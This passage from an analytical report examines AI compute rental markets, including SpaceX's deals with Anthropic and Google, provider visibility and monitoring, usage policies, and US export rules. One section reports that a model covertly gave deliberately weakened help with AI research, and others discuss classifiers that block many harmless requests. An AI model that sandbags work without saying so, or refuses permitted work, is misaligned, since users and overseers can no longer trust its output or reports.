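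SpaceX's accounts show that one customer, listed as "Customer B", supplied 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5.03 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic. The payments average $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June and October rates, as expected while SpaceX was still delivering chips.

### The price per chip

The June terms imply a price per chip-hour, taking an average month as 730 hours:

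$$\frac{\$1{,}250{,}000{,}000}{325{,}000 \times 730} \approx \$5.27$$

Anthropic is renting working data centres, so the fee has to cover the buildings, power, cooling and networks as well as the chips. The figure is also an average across the older Hopper and newer Blackwell chips in Colossus 1.

The same calculation gives $11.46 an hour for Google, more than twice Anthropic's price. The mix of chips could explain much of that gap. If 200,000 of Anthropic's 325,000 chips were Hoppers at $2.70 an hour, the other 125,000 would have cost about $9.40 an hour, not far below Google's price. The $2.70 figure is the top of SemiAnalysis's April range for a one-year H100 contract. Google's price is also within the $10 to $12 that SpaceX's largest Blackwell customers were paying in November.

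Google pays $11.46, about five times what SemiAnalysis estimates a large owner spends to run a B300. A hyperscaler that needs chips at short notice therefore pays roughly the same mark-up as other renters.

### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 partly because it didn't suit the company's own work. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting it to its other data centres because data took too long to travel between sites and the chips didn't match.

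Both problems matter much more in training than in inference, because chips training one model together have to wait for the slowest chip or connection. SpaceX had moved its training to Colossus II, and Anthropic planned to use the rented chips mainly to serve Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive. The data centre was therefore worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

But this can't explain the whole deal. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 chips, so roughly 100,000 of the 325,000 must be elsewhere, presumably in Colossus II, where SpaceX trains its Grok models. *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that SpaceX said it had enough capacity for its own models and expected to sign more such contracts. SpaceX planned to make renting a permanent business. A slide for investors in its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) lists "selling compute" beside "selling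 intelligence" as a way to earn money from its data centres.

SpaceX can also take the chips back for its own use. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* quotes the company telling investors that the arrangement allowed "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives". Under the October terms, SpaceX would have to wait for the initial periods to end and then give 90 days' notice, so it could get the first chips back in April 2027 at the earliest.

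So far, SpaceX has moved in the other direction. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk has told engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offence and has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which makes images and videos. Musk also warned that renting out the chips might be more profitable than using them to develop new AI. If SpaceX could rent out 1,000 Blackwell chips at $10 an hour each, leaving them idle for a day would cost it $240,000.

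In June, SpaceX told investors that people used Grok Imagine to make about ten billion images and more than two billion videos a month. But a company can earn less from running even a popular product on a chip than from renting the chip out, especially if most people use the product for free.

SpaceX now rents compute to Anthropic and Google. Udinmwen reports that this brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, but the share is probably lower, because SpaceX's AI business also includes Grok, the social network X and the coding tool Cursor. Even so, a customer that supplies a third of revenue is important enough to affect how SpaceX plans its own research.

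### Will Anthropic and Google stay?

In November, reports suggested that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX after mid-2027. Musk responded that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Seyfferth's *Musk* (2026) reports that later that month he said Anthropic wanted ten more gigawatts. That is nearly six times the roughly 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX had running at the end of September. Musk said Google wanted more as well, according to Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026).

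Anthropic and Google can both leave in 2027 under their contracts. Those contracts are better evidence than Musk's statements about strong demand, which don't commit either tenant to anything. Musk runs a public company whose value depends partly on how long its tenants stay, so he has a reason to describe demand as strong.

Anthropic has a financial reason to leave SpaceX. It bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and said in its filing that this cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). If the premium was just 13%, it would be about as large as Anthropic's $567 million operating loss that quarter. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier in the filing, but the amount is very close to what Customer B paid SpaceX. Anthropic also plans to replace short-term compute as cheaper long-term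 capacity arrives, so Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop SpaceX first.

However, the replacement may come late. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments involve cancellable contracts, or capacity that depends on suppliers obtaining finance, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Its firmer contracts with other suppliers should provide a lot of capacity sooner. But if its need for compute keeps growing quickly, it may have to keep the SpaceX chips as well as the new ones.

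The right to leave also affects the price. If market rents rise well above what Anthropic pays, SpaceX can give notice and ask for more. If rents fall, Anthropic can threaten to leave unless SpaceX charges less. After March 2027, the contract will therefore work more like a series of three-month rentals, although moving such a large operation would be slow and expensive for Anthropic.

SpaceX's revenue forecast depends on rents staying high. The company expects its AI infrastructure to bring in $300 billion to $500 billion once it has ten gigawatts running, according to IT之家. At about 24,000 GB300s per 50 megawatts, ten gigawatts would power 4.8 million chips. If the forecast is for one year, SpaceX would have to earn an average of $7 to $12 per chip for every hour of that year. Those are shortage prices, and that much new supply would tend to push them down.

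### Microsoft serves its own products first

SpaceX has cut back its own products while serving tenants, whereas Microsoft has favored its own. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, Microsoft executives told Business Insider in July 2026 that compute was so short that Copilot, the company's AI assistant, got capacity before customers of its Azure cloud. Microsoft still wanted to rent out machines, and was raising its cloud sales quotas by 30% even though the service was already short of capacity.

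Microsoft had told investors much the same thing six months earlier, on its January 2026 earnings call. Finance chief Amy Hood said that new GPUs went first to the Copilot products and then to research teams, and that Azure customers got the rest. Azure had grown 39% in the previous quarter. Hood said growth would have been above 40% if all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure.

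The cost was therefore at least one percentage point of growth. Azure brought in more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025, so a percentage point is worth roughly $190 million in an average quarter. The cost may have been several times that, because "above 40%" has no upper limit.

Microsoft could still be right to run Copilot on chips it could otherwise rent out, though outsiders can't check whether doing so is worth more to the company. A slow Copilot might put off companies that also pay for Word, Excel and Teams, so the chips that run it may protect much more revenue than Copilot earns directly. Microsoft also controls the price and design of its own products, while a cloud customer can move to a competitor.

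Microsoft doesn't seem to be putting its own products first to shut out rival AI developers. Anthropic's draft filing included $31 billion of commitments to Microsoft, even though Claude competes with Copilot for some of the same work. The priority is more likely to affect ordinary Azure customers, because anyone who asks for a machine on demand has to wait behind Microsoft's own products and, in practice, behind customers who reserved capacity years ahead.

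Microsoft's priority for its own products can hurt or help a small firm. The firm may get an error message when it tries to rent machines from Azure to run an open-weight model, but if it subscribes to Copilot, it benefits from the same chips and may get more reliable service.

### What Amazon and Google sell to rival labs

Amazon and Google have rented out more capacity in total than SpaceX has. The draft filing Parekh described included commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud and $110 billion to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's $31 billion brings the total promised to the three hyperscalers to $252 billion. All three sell their own AI products, and Google's Gemini models compete with Claude most directly.

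These contracts give Anthropic a slower but more secure supply than SpaceX's. The Amazon deal of April 2026 was for more than $100 billion over ten years and up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. That averages a little over $10 billion a year. SpaceX will charge about $37 billion a year once it has delivered everything, but either side can end that arrangement in 2027.

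Google also supplies Anthropic with TPUs, its own AI chips. Anthropic's agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom covers about 3.5 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031. Google thus plans to supply a competitor for years while paying SpaceX for Nvidia chips to serve its own customers. It may have promised the TPUs before it knew how much computing power it would need, and it earns money from them whether businesses choose Gemini or Claude.

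Anthropic is a special case because Amazon and Google own stakes in it. A better test is whether an owner also sells to its partner's rivals. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission worried that owners might not, but in November 2025 Amazon signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. At least for very large customers, owning part of one lab hasn't stopped Amazon from renting chips to another.

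A cloud company that sells a rival a lot of capacity could still hold back by keeping its newest chips for itself or by delivering the rival's chips later than its own. But if owners had generally refused to rent to rivals, Anthropic would have gone without most of its compute, and OpenAI without a good part of the compute it uses.

### Meta's plan to sell spare capacity

Meta has bought chips mainly for its own use. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that it was building a cloud business to sell its spare capacity. In *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Meta could rent out raw computing power, as neoclouds do, or sell access to AI models running on its machines, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service.

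The plan was at an early stage and could still change, but Meta had reportedly placed it in a new unit, Meta Compute, led by its head of infrastructure and two other senior figures. Investors had worried for months about Meta's AI spending and what it would get in return, and they welcomed the news. Shareholders may therefore push Meta to rent out its spare chips even if its managers would rather keep them for future models.

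Which of the two versions Meta chooses matters a lot to small actors. Raw capacity would probably go mostly to a few large tenants, because they are less work for a newcomer to serve. Hosted models would let anyone buy a few dollars' worth of Meta's compute by the token. Since other companies already host the best open-weight models, Meta would have to compete with them on price.

A small firm could use Meta's spare capacity for work that can wait. But Meta would have less to sell whenever its own demand rose, so the firm would need a fixed-term contract before building a product on that capacity.

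### How much of this reaches small actors?

In its filing, SpaceX describes its tenants as "a limited number of third parties". Under the June contract terms, Anthropic and Google rented about 435,000 chips between them. Under the October terms, Anthropic pays another $1.85 billion a month. If all of that goes to Blackwell chips at $10 to $12 an hour per chip, Anthropic is renting another 210,000 to 250,000, which brings the two companies' total to roughly 650,000 to 690,000.

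Musk aimed to have more than a million GPUs running by the end of 2026. If he does, his two largest tenants would have between half and two-thirds of SpaceX's chips, depending on how far the total exceeds a million. Small tenants would have to share the rest with Grok, SpaceX's other projects and any other large customers, so they could directly rent well under half of the fleet, and probably far less.

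SpaceX quotes prices for small clusters, and since late November those prices have matched the rate that large tenants pay. At $10 per chip per hour, the firm with $1 million a year could rent 11 Blackwell chips all year, if SpaceX accepted an order that small. The person with $10,000 could rent eight of them for about five days.

Small actors get much more of this capacity indirectly, by buying tokens. Anthropic rents chips by the hundred thousand and sells the output in amounts that anyone can afford. If SpaceX's Customer B is Anthropic, as Bloomberg reported, then Anthropic paid SpaceX about 30% of its $17.0 billion revenue in the third quarter.

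All of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue. At that average, about $870 of the $1,500 the person pays for a 100-million-token run would go toward compute and infrastructure, and the remaining $630 or so toward staff and everything else Anthropic does. Running the model for that person may cost less than $870, since the average probably includes some compute for research.

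In return, the small buyer avoids the hardest part of renting, which is the risk of a long-term commitment. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to enormous payments while its own customers can leave at any time. If demand falls, Anthropic still has to pay for its long-term capacity, and it may cut prices or raise usage limits to fill it. A small firm that rented its own machines for three years would have to carry that risk itself.

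This protection doesn't apply when demand is higher than expected, because the lab then decides who waits. It can tighten limits for small accounts to protect its largest customers, or move chips from serving customers to training its next model. A small actor could then lose access to reasoning even while SpaceX, Google and Amazon were renting out more chips than ever.

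## What can a provider see, and whom does it refuse?

A small actor who has the money and finds spare capacity still needs the provider's permission. The provider can turn the customer away, or take the money and deliver less than the customer asked for, openly or secretly. How selective it can be depends on how much it can see, which varies with whether it sells tokens from a closed model, tokens from an open-weight model it hosts, or access to bare chips.

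### What each provider can see

A company that sells tokens from its own closed model can see nearly everything. The model needs readable text to answer a question, so the text has to reach the company's servers in that form. The company can check each request and reply with classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to spot misuse. It can also store the text and look for patterns across days or accounts. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a customer suspected of breaking the rules may receive a warning, face a lower limit, or lose the account.

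A company that hosts open-weight models can technically see just as much, but it may choose not to look. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a 2024 guide to Amazon's model-hosting service, describes automatic classifiers that may screen requests and replies, even for models Amazon didn't make. No human reads the requests or replies. Other hosts keep no text, and some customers choose them for that reason. A refusal by one host also matters less, because the customer can switch to another.

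A provider that rents out bare chips normally doesn't see the prompts customers send to their models. It knows who signed the contract, how they pay, how many chips they use and when those chips are busy. Its engineers could often get into a rented machine, but a provider known for doing that would soon lose its customers.

| | Closed-model tokens | Hosted open-weight tokens | Bare chips |
|---|---|---|---|
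| Text of requests | Visible | Visible, though some hosts discard it | Normally hidden |
| Identity, payments, scale of use | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Can the provider refuse one question? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it substitute a weaker model? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it end access? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A provider that rents out compute has only one real sanction, and it is drastic, while a provider that sells tokens from a closed model can limit one kind of question without restricting other uses.

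### What a cloud can learn without reading anything

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposed making more use of cloud providers' limited view of their customers. A few large providers stand between the chipmakers and thousands of AI developers, so a government can supervise the developers through the providers. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules against those who break them. They argued that providers could do much of this without reading confidential data, because they already have enough information to estimate what kind of work a customer is doing and how much compute it takes.

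The kind of work shows in the pattern of use. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and moves a great deal of data between them. Inference rises and falls with demand, and needs less traffic between machines. The amount of compute is

$$C = n\,t\,F\,u$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $t$ the time in seconds, $F$ the most operations a chip can perform per second and $u$ the share of that maximum it achieves. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 40% of that, the 40 H100s that the firm with $1 million a year could rent would perform about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a year. The 500,000 H100s of the lab that spends $1 billion a month would perform $10^{26}$ in about six days. $10^{26}$ was the reporting threshold for training runs in the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that Heim and colleagues used as a case study.

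This method works well for finding the lab but is useless for judging a single question. By Ord's arithmetic, an answer of 100 million tokens takes roughly $10^{20}$ operations, a millionth of that threshold. Heim and colleagues were mainly concerned with frontier developers, so they didn't need to catch such a small user. But inference scaling makes this gap more important, because someone can now rent a few machines, download a strong open-weight model, and get deep reasoning without training anything.

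Government rules aside, closed-model developers have gone further than cloud providers in adopting these ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI both verify some customers' identities, keep records of at least some use, and close accounts. They can also judge the content of a request, which Heim and colleagues didn't ask cloud providers to do.

### What confidential computing changes

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or on its way to a server, but the server has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted or sealed off from the machine's operator even while the chips are using it. Nvidia's H100 and its successors support this.

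Renters can check what software a machine is running, without relying on the provider's word, through a process called attestation. Before sending anything sensitive, the renter's software requests a report from the machine, which the chip signs with a built-in key. The report contains a fingerprint of the software the machine is running. If the fingerprint matches the software the renter expects, the renter's computer releases the key that decrypts the weights and the questions.

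With attestation, someone renting bare chips relies on the chipmaker and the security of its hardware, which may have flaws, instead of trusting the provider. The provider can still see the customer's identity, payments and scale of use, and can still switch the machine off. So confidential computing does little to limit the kind of monitoring that Heim and colleagues proposed.

Confidential computing could change more for closed models. A developer could run its model in a sealed environment and let customers verify that nobody can read or store their questions. Automatic classifiers could still work inside, but human reviewers would have nothing to examine, and attacks spread over many requests would be harder to spot. The technology could also protect the developer's weights from the owner of the chips or a customer. In principle, a small actor could then run a closed model privately on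 rented chips, which would ease the trade-off between using the best model and keeping full control. But the developer would have to agree, and it would lose much of its ability to detect misuse.

### What the rules ban

Providers' rules mostly prohibit crime and harm to other people. AWS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) and CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) both predate ChatGPT. Google Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* and Nebius' *Acceptable Use Policy* are similarly broad. Fluidstack, a neocloud that began as a marketplace for other companies' spare chips, includes a ban in its *Acceptable Use* that could apply to an ordinary small business.

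| Provider | Examples of what it bans | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Fraud, incitement to violence, sexual exploitation of children | Amazon can change the policy by posting a new version |
| Google Cloud | Violating other people's legal rights | The customer must also keep its own users within the rules |
| CoreWeave | Listed material and activities, plus others that CoreWeave judges to be within the policy's scope | The customer answers for anyone using the account, even without permission |
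| Nebius | Illegal, harmful or fraudulent activity | Nebius can suspend access or delete content at once, without notice |
| Fluidstack | Renting or hosting the service for third parties, security testing of its systems | The ban covers subletting |
| Anthropic | Weapons work, unauthorised hacking, mass deception, training models on Claude's output without permission | Classifiers and other monitoring, with milder penalties before a ban |
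| OpenAI | Similar harms, and using its output to build competing models | Identity or business checks for some models |

AWS's *Responsible AI Policy* (2025) adds rules for Amazon's AI services, banning uses such as deliberate disinformation and unlawful tracking. It also covers other companies' models that Amazon hosts, but someone who rents a plain machine from Amazon and installs the same model falls under the older, more general policy.

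Fluidstack's ban on resale matters because subletting was one of the few ways to get chips in early 2026. The ban would also stop a start-up from renting Fluidstack's machines to host an open-weight model for paying customers, unless the start-up's contract allowed it. A large customer can negotiate such terms. CoreWeave's contract with Meta includes the acceptable-use policy, but also separate documents on security, maintenance and service levels. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* bind an ordinary customer to the standard policy as soon as they create an account.

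Anthropic's rules are much more detailed. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such rules. Two of the rules limit what a small actor can do with reasoning it has paid for.

Anthropic bans customers from training other models on Claude's output without its permission. A firm can keep and sell most of the answers it buys, but it can't use them to train a cheaper model of its own. Buyers of tokens therefore usually can't do what an owner can, which is to train a better model on its current model's best answers.

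The other provision requires a qualified person to review certain advice and decisions about individuals, including legal advice, medical diagnosis, lending and hiring. Suppose each review takes ten minutes and costs $10. That adds about 13% to the cost of a five-million-token answer at $75. But an ordinary thousand-token answer costs 1.5 cents, so the review would cost more than 600 times as much as the answer. Review may well be sensible when someone's job or health is at stake, but it also prevents a firm in these fields from handling more cases just by buying more tokens.

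Model makers also seem to publish more about enforcement than companies that rent out compute. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) links its new rules on hacking to the misuse described in the company's first threat report, from March 2025. Such reports describe attackers the company caught, so they don't help an honest customer estimate the chance of losing an account by mistake.

### Who can use the strongest models

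In April 2026 Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies that defend or run important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small actor could not have gained access by offering to pay more. About 50 organisations had access through this programme, called Project Glasswing, before Anthropic expanded it in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

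On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to approved users as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

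The same arrangement still applies to the newest versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can buy Fable 5.2 for $40 per million output tokens, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. At that price, the person with $10,000 can still afford two runs of 100 million tokens.

The restrictions have eased unevenly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in August, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about lab results or a biology course now mostly get through. But the company still considered Fable unsuitable for professional biology and drug development, because work on a treatment can look much like work on a weapon. Its example is captopril, a blood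 pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that a dangerous one has to look very innocent to get past, a practice its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. Most people whose requests are blocked are therefore likely to be honest. Suppose one session in a thousand is a real attempt at misuse, and the classifiers catch 99% of those but also flag 4% of all other sessions. They would flag about 4.1% of sessions, and 98% of those would be innocent. Even if false alarms fell by 85%, innocent sessions would still make up 86% of the flagged ones.

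A high share of false alarms doesn't make the safeguards a mistake, because a false alarm usually means a somewhat weaker answer, while a missed attack could harm a great many people who never agreed to the risk. How much the safeguards prevent depends on what attackers could do without Fable. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones, so in that case the safeguards were restricting an ability that was already available elsewhere. When only the best closed model has a hacking ability, limiting it gives defenders perhaps half a year to fix their software, given how far open-weight models trail in hacking.

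### What the safeguards do to a long run

The figure of 5% of sessions understates the risk for the person who buys one very long run. Suppose an ordinary session consists of 20 requests and has a 5% chance of triggering a classifier, while a run of 100 million tokens takes 1,000 requests. If every request were equally likely to trigger one, the long run would have a 92% chance of at least one interruption:

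$$1 - 0.95^{1000/20} \approx 0.92$$

The risk of triggering a provider's classifiers depends heavily on the subject. A run on virology might be stopped at the first request, while one on number theory might never be flagged. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent can trigger one by opening a web page even if the user has written nothing suspicious.

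What happens next depends on how the person bought the tokens. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation moves to a weaker model by default and stays there until the user switches back. Through the API, which lets a customer's software send requests directly, the model stops unless the customer has set up a replacement. Someone who leaves a run going overnight could find that it halted after an hour, or that a weaker model did most of the work.

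Some refusals also cost the customer money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model writes anything, and says that charging for them helps to disrupt coordinated attacks. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, an honest customer whose 100,000-token request was blocked would pay only about a dollar, but would get nothing for it.

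The safeguards also make it harder for buyers to judge how good a model is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the model refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days. Small buyers rely on independent tests more than large companies do, since large companies can afford to run their own.

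### When the restricted work is AI research

Fable 5 originally had another limit. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, without telling users, the model gave deliberately weakened help with some advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. After less than two days of backlash, the company apologised and made the limit visible.

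The hidden version was hard to defend because a researcher who gets a weakened answer without knowing it may drop a good idea that seems to have failed. After an open refusal, they can use another model. Hidden limits would also have made buyers' own tests of the model unreliable.

The visible limit remains for a narrow set of tasks, including some work on training infrastructure and chip design. It is harder to justify than the limits on biology and hacking. Anthropic argues that the limit avoids speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. But those developers are its competitors, and Anthropic can use its own model for the same work. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, wrote on social media that this increases the "power imbalance" between the leading lab and everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument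 that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

This is close to partial foreclosure. It affects only a tiny share of requests, so most small actors will never notice. But those requests come from the people who might build an alternative to renting from Anthropic, including academics and open-model developers. Even with a visible notice, they don't get the same tool that Anthropic's researchers have.

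### Identity and location checks

OpenAI began introducing identity checks for its API in April 2025. Under the original rules, reported by Singh in Business Standard, an organisation needed a government ID from a supported country, each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations would not qualify. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now lists two kinds of check, and a customer may need either or both. The business check asks for the organisation's legal name, registered or operating address and tax details, which could be a problem for a person working alone. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has also required a hardware passkey (a small physical device that proves who is logging in) for its most capable hacking models, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*.

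Anthropic began checking some Claude users' IDs in April 2026. It may also ban accounts created in countries it doesn't serve, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that, depending on the method, Anthropic can store a scan of the ID, a photo or video of the user, and measurements of their face. The policy Techzine describes exempts business and API customers, so an ordinary subscriber may have to hand over more personal data than a company that uses far more inference.

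In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a long-standing user complains that OpenAI refused them access even though their ID passed, gave no reason and didn't allow another attempt. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and OpenAI may have had a good reason that it couldn't share without helping attackers. But without a reason or an appeal, an honest user can't correct a mistake. Anyone who expects to need a restricted model should apply well before the work starts.

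A company that doesn't know who its customers are can end up excluding all of them. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with immediate effect. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the Americans it was still allowed to serve. Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July, after the government lifted the order. Better identity checks would have spared American customers nearly three weeks without Fable 5, but they wouldn't have helped foreign customers and would make it easier to exclude them next time.

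### Large customers get more privacy

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping requests to its strongest models, and the models' replies, for 30 days. The rule, described in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, applies on every platform that sells those models, so customers can't avoid it by buying through a cloud company. The change mainly affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing, since it already stored consumers' conversations.

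Keeping records helps a provider catch attackers who split a harmful project into many requests that each look innocent. A classifier that checks each request separately can't connect them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) also describes attackers using credentials stolen from business customers. Anthropic can detect this only by comparing an account's behaviour over time, so monitoring protects some customers as well as the public.

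Large customers objected, and Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them on an alternative that lets the monitoring data stay in cloud storage the customer controls. Automatic systems still look for misuse, but any alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Eligible customers could use Fable without Anthropic retaining their data while they waited for the new system. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep the data themselves. OpenAI offers approved businesses its most capable models without storing their requests or replies.

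Small customers gain much less. The June rule still applies to subscribers without an enterprise plan, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Even a small firm that qualified for the new system would need someone to handle the alerts, which is harder for a company of five people than for a bank with a security team.

Anthropic also plans to consider an account's record when deciding what to block. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" as one way to reduce false alarms. That should help a firm that has used Claude for years without trouble. A new customer with one urgent problem has no such record and may face the strictest checks as well as the lowest rate limits.

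The limits therefore matter most to a small actor working on a sensitive subject without an institution behind them. Someone with $10,000 and a hard mathematics problem can buy almost the same reasoning as a large company. An independent biologist with the same budget may have to use a weaker closed model, apply for access and wait for a decision that could take longer than the project, or run an open-weight model on a rented machine. The last option would keep the work private, but the model is probably several months behind the best closed models.

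## What does the law require of clouds that rent out AI chips?

The law requires little of a cloud that rents a few chips to an ordinary customer. The cloud can't serve people on sanctions lists, but most identity checks and limits on use are voluntary. The big exception is a US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence before data centres abroad can supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies from China and some other countries.

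### How rented chips escaped export controls

The US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company couldn't import an H100, but it could rent one in Malaysia, because export law covered moving goods across borders and a rented chip stays where it is. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. It concluded in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity fell outside the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley.

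In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a remedy borrowed from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their clients are. Compute providers would identify customers above some threshold of use, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argued that this could be more precise than blocking chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's compute or cut it off at any time, while an exported chip is hard to get back. They wanted the threshold to change as AI advanced so that it covered only frontier developers.

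BIS proposed something similar for American clouds in January 2024. A cloud would have to find out which of its customers were foreign and record their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do this too. The proposal set no minimum purchase, so even a foreign student renting one small server would have to identify themselves. A cloud would also have to report to the government, normally within 15 days, when a foreign customer trained a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The 2023 executive order behind this reporting duty set a provisional threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

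President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The identity checks rest on a different order, which Trump signed in January 2021. But BIS doesn't appear to have issued a final rule on either requirement, so the proposal still isn't binding after almost three years.

The Biden administration also tried to control the chips themselves. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that the rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It did warn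 cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial rentals remained legal.

### Which rentals now need a licence

The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers the chips already subject to the toughest export controls, including Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and B300. Anyone who exports these chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout, as a presidential order requires.

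Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts, but a French company doesn't count just because it employs a Chinese engineer.

If a Thai operator buys 5,000 B200s to rent to a lab in Beijing, the exporter needs a licence before shipping them. If the operator instead buys the chips for a Thai bank and later decides to rent them to the Beijing lab, the operator needs a licence for the change of use. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that this requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server, because it has no exemption for products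 with only a small American component.

BIS hasn't declared every cloud rental an export, and Wiley concludes that the old position survives in a much narrower form. The licence requirement still depends on someone exporting or transferring a chip, so chips that have never left the US seem to fall outside it. A Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia would instead fall under the unfinished 2024 proposal.

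BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. But a small operator with one prospective Chinese customer may turn that customer away to avoid the paperwork.

### How much computing is "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed that US export controls already used. Roughly,

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

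An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 and puts the threshold at about 758 H100s. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 are enough. At the late-November rents given earlier, 758 H100s cost nearly $20 million a year and 333 B200s cost nearly $28 million.

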